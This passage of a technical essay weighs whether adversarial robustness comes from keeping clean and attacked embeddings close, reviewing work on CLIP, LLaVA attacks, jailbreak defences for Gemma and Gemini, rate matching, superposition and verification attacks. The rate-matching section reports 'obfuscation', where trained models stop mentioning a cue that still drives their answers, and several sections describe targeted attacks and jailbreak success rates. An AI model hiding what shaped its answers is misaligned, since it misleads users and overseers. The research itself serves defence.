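where x is a clean image and z a perturbed copy. The loss uses no labels and no negatives.

Let D be the largest distance between φ(z) and φ₀(x) over all allowed z for a given image x. The clean image is an allowed z, so training moved its embedding by at most D, and the new clean and adversarial embeddings are at most 2D apart. A small D therefore keeps adversarial embeddings close to clean ones and keeps clean embeddings close to their original positions, so the clean embeddings' distances to the boundaries barely change.

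A small D also prevents label changes, through a version of the no-flip guarantee suited to CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound on how much a shift in an embedding can change its cosine similarity to a caption. For a perturbed image, the bound is 2D/‖φ₀(x)‖. If the original encoder's top caption leads every other caption in similarity by more than twice this amount, no allowed attack can change the label.

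The next table compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains CLIP adversarially on ImageNet labels. FARE trains on the same photographs without the labels. The attacks were AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
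| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

This is good evidence that forcing closeness can make a network robust, because nothing else in FARE's loss rewards correct answers under attack. But it does not fully isolate closeness as the cause. The encoder trained at 4/255 lost 12 points of clean accuracy on the 13 other datasets, so many clean embeddings must have moved far enough to cross a decision boundary.

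Accuracy also fell unevenly across datasets. On satellite photographs, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. On PCAM, a set of tissue images in two classes, this encoder scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at 4/255, about what it would score by giving every image the same answer. No attack can change a constant answer, so including PCAM inflates the robust average. Without PCAM, FARE's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to about 0.1 (31.0% compared with 30.9%).

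On ImageNet itself, TeCoA was 11 points more robust than FARE at 4/255. Training for the right answer worked better than training for closeness when the labels matched the task. FARE's advantage is that it changes the original embeddings less, which matters for systems built on them.

LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with FARE's and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. They ran attacks meant to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attacks succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that limit. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, and a 500-step version was much less successful. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA's average score on clean images fell from 76.2 to 65.0.

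In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues, including Schlarmann, extended the same loss to CLIP's text encoder and obtained the gains on news classification described earlier. Their results make it less likely that FARE's success depends on something specific to images.

### Replacing a language model's activations

In a language model, the nearest thing to an embedding is the activations, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to force activations together without any training. They ran the model on a clean question and saved its activations. Then they added a user's wrong opinion to the question, ran the model again, and overwrote the new activations with the saved ones at every layer and every position in the prompt.

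With patching, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. This is weaker evidence for closeness than it first seems, because the result is close to guaranteed. If the saved activations replace everything the model computed about the prompt, it will answer almost as it would answer the clean question.

The numbers fit this reading. The questions come from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which this model is right 61% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick any particular one on 13% of clean questions and avoid it on 87%. Patching at only one layer, which leaves the model other ways to access the user's opinion, gave 65%. This confirms that identical activations produce the same answer, but it doesn't show how much partly reducing the distance would help.

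Activation training is a better test of that, because it brings activations closer without making them identical. On the same model, it raised avoidance of the wrong answer to 64.0%, achieving about 40% of the improvement from full patching. Training the model to match outputs gave 61.7%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the altered one, reached 72.0% without any loss term for activations.

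Training the models' outputs worked much better against jailbreaks in all five models. The table shows attack success rates on ClearHarm, one of the two test sets averaged to get the 38.1% and 5.7% reported earlier for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Before training | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
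| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

Activation training helped every model, so the closeness objective is useful, but it may have been limited by matching too few token positions. Matching activations at all positions made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the ending that the clean and altered prompts shared. That ending can be very short when a jailbreak adds text after the request.

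The rise in activation distance during output training of Gemma 3 4B, described earlier, could have two components, because the distance seems to run to the *initial* model's activations on the clean prompt. Write h for the current model's activations, h₀ for the initial model's, c for the clean prompt and w for the altered one. Then

h(w) − h₀(c) = [h(w) − h(c)] + [h(c) − h₀(c)]

The first bracket is the gap between the two prompts in the current model, which is the gap that the closeness explanation concerns. The second is how far training has moved the activations on the clean prompt. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and training halves it to 1, but also moves the clean activations by 3 in a perpendicular direction. The measured distance is then the square root of 1 + 9, or about 3.2, so it has risen even though the prompts are closer. General drift could therefore explain the whole increase.

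### Matching behaviour instead of activations

A newer method gives up on matching activations or whole responses. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to a prompt with a misleading cue and many to the same prompt without it. They then use reinforcement learning to bring together the rates at which the model gives the answer that the cue suggests. An answer to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

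−(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is the rate with the cue, p_ref the rate without it, and T is 1 if this answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If the rates are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14.

Imran and colleagues trained on one type of cue and tested on five others. With Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and output training reduced how often the model followed the new cues by about the same amount. With GPT OSS 20B, rate matching reduced how often the model followed the new cues on average, but output training didn't. Output training did better on the cue used in training.

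Imran and colleagues also checked whether models mentioned the cue when it had changed their answer. Output training made such mentions much rarer. The researchers call this obfuscation, because the cue still influences the model but the response no longer reveals it. Rate matching mostly avoided this, although GPT OSS 20B did mention the training cue less often. Output training had rewarded responses for looking like those to a clean prompt, and a response can look clean while the cue still determines the answer. Much as with logit pairing, a model can satisfy a closeness objective without gaining the robustness it was meant to produce.

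Rate matching has no term for activations, so it would be well suited to testing whether robustness leads to closeness, if researchers measured the clean and adversarial prompts in the same version of the model.

Other defences for language models deliberately move representations apart. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a triplet loss for harmful requests, with the form

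ReLU( d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m )

The loss is zero once the representation h′ is closer to its positive partner p than to the negative h by at least the margin m. A second term does the converse for harmless requests. The paper shows that two earlier defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, are special cases, and says that neither explicitly separates harmless representations from harmful ones. Such separation could make a model refuse disguised requests even if the disguise moves their representations as far as before. So a lower attack success rate from the combined loss would not be evidence that closeness in particular improves robustness.

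### Superposition as a rival cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a different cause of vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than its embedding has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps cause little interference when few features are active at once.

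An attacker can make interference between features add up. Suppose m features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker spreads an input change of length 1 evenly over them. Each feature changes by 1/√m, so the total effect on the target is 0.1 · √m. That is 0.2 with 4 overlapping features and 0.8 with 64.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

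h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features were active in the training data. When features are active less often, the network packs more of them into the same space. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make superposition's effect on vulnerability look smaller than it is.

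The evidence from a real image network is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. As a proxy, they measured how accurately sparse autoencoders could reconstruct each embedding from a few directions in a large dictionary. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks. Tight class clusters, like those Su and colleagues found after long adversarial training, would also make embeddings easier to reconstruct, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition.

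Superposition may explain why displacements are long, which would make it compatible with the closeness explanation. In the small networks, an input change δ displaces the embedding by exactly Wδ. The longest displacement per unit of input change is W's largest singular value, whose square is at least the sum of W's squared entries divided by the number of dimensions. Gorton and Lewis use that sum to count the represented features. (Their printed formula divides the sum by the number of features, probably by mistake, since they call the result features per dimension.) A network with five features per dimension must therefore have some input change that moves the embedding at least √5, or about 2.2, times as far as the input. Less superposition lowers this minimum, so a network that represents fewer features can have shorter worst-case displacements.

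These small networks would also suit the blocking test. They use the same matrix W to encode and decode, so they can't stretch their embeddings and compensate in the head. An experimenter could hold W's largest singular value fixed during adversarial training and measure how much of the robustness gain remained.

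## Different inputs with near-identical embeddings

The distances discussed so far are between an input and an altered copy that should get the same label. Two inputs that should get different labels can also have nearly the same embedding, even when each input's embedding is close to that of its adversarial copy.

### One embedding for every input

The extreme case is the constant encoder described earlier, which maps every input to one point. With ten equally common classes, a classifier using this encoder is right only 10% of the time, yet the clean-adversarial distance is zero, the best possible value. The normalised displacement is undefined because it divides by the typical distance between clean embeddings, which is also zero.

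The negatives in contrastive training penalise this collapse. If all embeddings are equal, the positive and the N negatives are equally similar to the input, so p⁺ is 1/(N + 1) and the InfoNCE loss is log(N + 1). With 32,768 negatives, a queue length Meng and colleagues tried, the loss is about 10.4.

A collision between two texts adds far less to the loss. If an input, its positive and one negative share an embedding, and all the other negatives are far enough away to ignore, then p⁺ is 1/2 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. AG's News has 120,000 training texts, so any particular text is in the queue about 27% of the time, and the collision adds an average of about 0.19 to the loss for each of the two texts. Averaged over the whole dataset, it adds about 0.000003. Training may well leave the collision in place if separating the two texts would raise the loss elsewhere.

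Training with labels can also leave different images with near-identical embeddings. A classification loss penalises two training images for sharing an embedding only if they belong to different classes, and it does not directly constrain images outside the training set.

### Copying another image's embedding

Small changes to an image can produce a collision on demand. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated guide image and searched for the image I that solves

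min over I of ‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖², with ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

where φ gives the embedding, I_s is the source and I_g the guide. They set δ to 10 out of 255, and usually attacked the last layer before the class scores in Caffenet, an early ImageNet network.

The altered image still looked like the source, but the distance between its embedding and the guide's was on average only 12% of the distance between the source's embedding and the guide's. In a test of 100 random pairs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's label. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the embeddings of other images.

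The architecture allows these collisions even without training, so training would have to remove them. When Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on Caffenet with random weights, the remaining distance was 26% for ordinary random weights and 12% for orthonormal ones.

This attack shows up as a large clean-adversarial distance. If the altered image's embedding ends up 12% of the source-guide distance away from the guide, it must have moved at least 88% of that distance. More generally, attacks can give two images the same embedding only if the two displacements add up to at least the distance between the clean embeddings. A network is therefore safe from this attack if its worst-case displacements are short and its clean embeddings are well separated, which is a point in favour of closeness.

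### Changing the image without changing the scores

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied the opposite error, in which the image changes completely but the class scores stay the same. They built an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards from any full set of outputs to an image. The first 1,000 outputs are the ImageNet class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18.

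In one experiment, researchers combined the class scores from one image with the outputs that the classifier ignores from a second image, then ran the invertible network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient search produced approximately the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

In these examples, the model wrongly gives both images the same score vector. Their embeddings before the head may still differ, since an ordinary head ignores many directions. But a measure of closeness that includes only what the head uses could not distinguish the two images.

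Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual classification loss. Let z_s be the class scores and z_n the ignored outputs. The information that the image x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Standard training increases only the label information in the class scores. Once a few features predict the training labels, using the others brings no further gain. One remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs that aren't used as class scores, while the encoder is trained to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into the scores.

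To test it, they added a shortcut to the MNIST training digits, either one pixel whose position indicated the class or a background texture that did. At test time they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. The table gives error rates on the test digits.

| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, usual loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
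| Invertible network, with the remedy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

These networks all made almost no errors on their training images. The fairer comparison is between the two invertible networks, where the remedy reduced error by 22 and 14 points, although Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise the gain over the ResNet. A single pixel could make such a network's embeddings of the training digits cluster perfectly by class.

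### Robustness to changes that people notice

These images differ from the originals far more than a normal attack would allow. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found the same error within the limits researchers use to test robustness. On MNIST, they moved the pixels of a digit towards a similar image of a different digit, staying within the limit, and asked people what they saw. They also made some examples by hand.

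One of the networks was proven, for 87% of test images, to keep the same label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This network agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples and only 12% of the handmade ones. Many of these errors follow from the proven guarantee. If it covers an image of a 3, and a change within the limit makes people read the image as an 8, the network must still label it 3.

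*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that networks trained for norm-bounded robustness were more vulnerable than undefended ones to examples whose correct label changes while the network's prediction does not. Tramèr and colleagues later attributed this to features that are too robust. If a feature predicts the training labels and persists through changes large enough to turn one digit into another, a network can rely on it and keep the same answer when it should change it.

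By contrast, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that embeddings from adversarially trained networks are approximately invertible, meaning that one can roughly reconstruct an image from its embedding. Completely different images should therefore seldom share an embedding, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that such collisions are rarer in robust networks. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training can make an encoder more sensitive to large changes in content while making it ignore small changes that matter.

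### Hard positives that change the label

The same problem can arise in contrastive training on text. The Geometry Attack accepts a replacement word if its vector is similar enough to the original word's. It can't check whether the replacement changes the text's label, because this stage of training has no labels.

Replacing "childlike" with "childish" in the invented film review line "The director brings a childlike eye to the story" turns praise into a complaint. The two words are related, so suppose the swap passes the filter. If positive reviews lie above 0 on some axis of the embedding space and negative ones below it, with the original line at 1 and the altered line at −1, the head labels both correctly.

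Contrastive training treats the altered line as a hard positive and pulls the two embeddings together, say to 0.9 and 0.5, which reduces the clean-adversarial distance from 2 to 0.4. The attack success rate also falls, because this swap no longer changes the label. But the model now labels a complaint as praise, so it has become worse even though both of the usual measurements have improved.

The attack may even be more likely to choose such swaps. It picks the candidate that moves the embedding farthest in the direction that raises the loss, and in a good encoder a word that reverses the meaning should move it farther than a true synonym does. Suppose 2% of the candidates that pass the filter reversed the label and the attack always chose them over the others. With ten candidates for each of eight words, about 80% of texts would have at least one such candidate. The real share of reversed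 labels is probably much lower, since a single word rarely decides the label of a long review, but a low error rate per candidate can still affect many texts.

The rates of changed labels and meanings mentioned earlier were measured on other attacks, so we can't infer from them how often a hard positive from the Geometry Attack has the wrong label.

Any damage doesn't show up in ordinary test accuracy. With clean fine-tuning, hard positives changed the accuracy of Meng and colleagues' models from 92.3% to 92.4% on IMDB and from 97.1% to 97.0% on Yelp. Fine-tuning with labels may have restored the distinctions that matter, or few test reviews may depend on them. Testing the models on pairs of reviews that differ by one word and have opposite labels would help distinguish between these explanations.

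### How much of input space a class fills

A class can also contain a vast number of inputs that no person would put in it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all images to which a network gives a particular class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to raise the confidence until it passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary:

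(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the jth principal direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set's dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with such a high dimension must pass close to every image, so a small change to any image is enough to reach it. They call the difference in dimension exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

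Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust ones. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had dimensions between roughly 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

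They also derive the distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 for d = 10 but only 2 for d = 3,060. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the 1.74 that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows, so the model reproduces the trend without predicting that attacks would succeed.

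The evidence from real networks is correlational, and I would put less weight on the dimension estimates than the headline numbers suggest.

The search starts from random noise and stops at 90% confidence. In a fragile network it probably stops almost immediately, so the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues also found that random images lie closer to the sets with higher dimensions, but early stopping would also explain this, so it is not independent confirmation. They did not change the dimension directly, so their claim that robustness requires a lower dimension remains a hypothesis.

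Contrastive training doesn't prevent different inputs from having similar embeddings. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues sampled images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom", whereas real images usually reach about 0.3. The samples looked like noise. The set of such images had a dimension above 135,000, in an input space of 150,528 dimensions, which was about the same as for a caption of random letters.

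These images may have different embeddings even though they share a caption. Two embeddings can each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the caption and still be 106 degrees apart. Pairwise distances between clean and adversarial examples cover only the regions around real test images, and a network can do fairly well there while accepting noise elsewhere with high confidence.

### Attacks on similarity

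Verification systems compare two embeddings to decide whether the inputs match, without assigning either input to a class. In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that judges whether the same person made two ballot marks. They trained a generator to alter images so that matching pairs become less similar and non-matching pairs more similar. The generator could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

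Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6%, compared with 66.0% under an attack based on PGD. Zhao and colleagues report similarities divided by a temperature of 0.07, which convert to these average cosine similarities:

| Pair | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Same hand | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| Different hands | 0.04 | 0.23 |

After the attack, marks by different writers were on average more similar than marks by the same writer. The accuracy of two signature-verification systems fell to about 50%, and that of a third fell to 32.4%. On balanced pairs, a system that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

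The attack altered both images in every pair. That is a strong assumption, because an attacker who submits a forged signature may have no way to alter the stored one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that protecting decision boundaries may matter less for such systems than preserving the similarities among embeddings. But the system still compares each similarity with a fixed threshold, and that threshold is a decision boundary for pairs. A version of the no-flip guarantee applies too. If a and b are embeddings of length 1, and a′ and b′ are their attacked versions, then

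|a′ · b′ − a · b| ≤ ‖a′ − a‖ + ‖b′ − b‖

The similarity of same-hand pairs fell by 0.87 on average, so the lengths of the two displacements in each pair must have added up to at least 0.87 on average. Measuring clean-adversarial distance would have revealed this attack, but not which pairs had become confusable, because that depends on the directions of the displacements. For example, an attack that rotated every embedding in the same way could produce long displacements without changing any similarity.

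### Robust to which changes?

A defender of the closeness explanation can reply that a robustness claim covers only a stated set of perturbations. A network that resists changes of 8/255 is not expected to handle random noise or an image with entirely different content. On this view, the images from Jacobsen and colleagues and from Salvatore and colleagues reveal other faults but do not undermine the original claim.

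The reply is correct, but it assumes that every change in the stated set preserves the true label. That is plausible for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but false for MNIST at 0.4, where the certificate was valid and the network's label still disagreed with what people saw. It is also doubtful for word swaps that only have to pass a similarity filter.

Choosing a better distance can't fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some distance, every input were closer to members of its own class than to members of any other. With one labelled example per class, we could then classify every input correctly by choosing the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define such a distance as 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

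Researchers can ask people to label a sample of the altered inputs and report embedding distances separately for pairs whose labels agree and pairs whose labels differ. A short distance is desirable when the labels agree but a fault when they differ.
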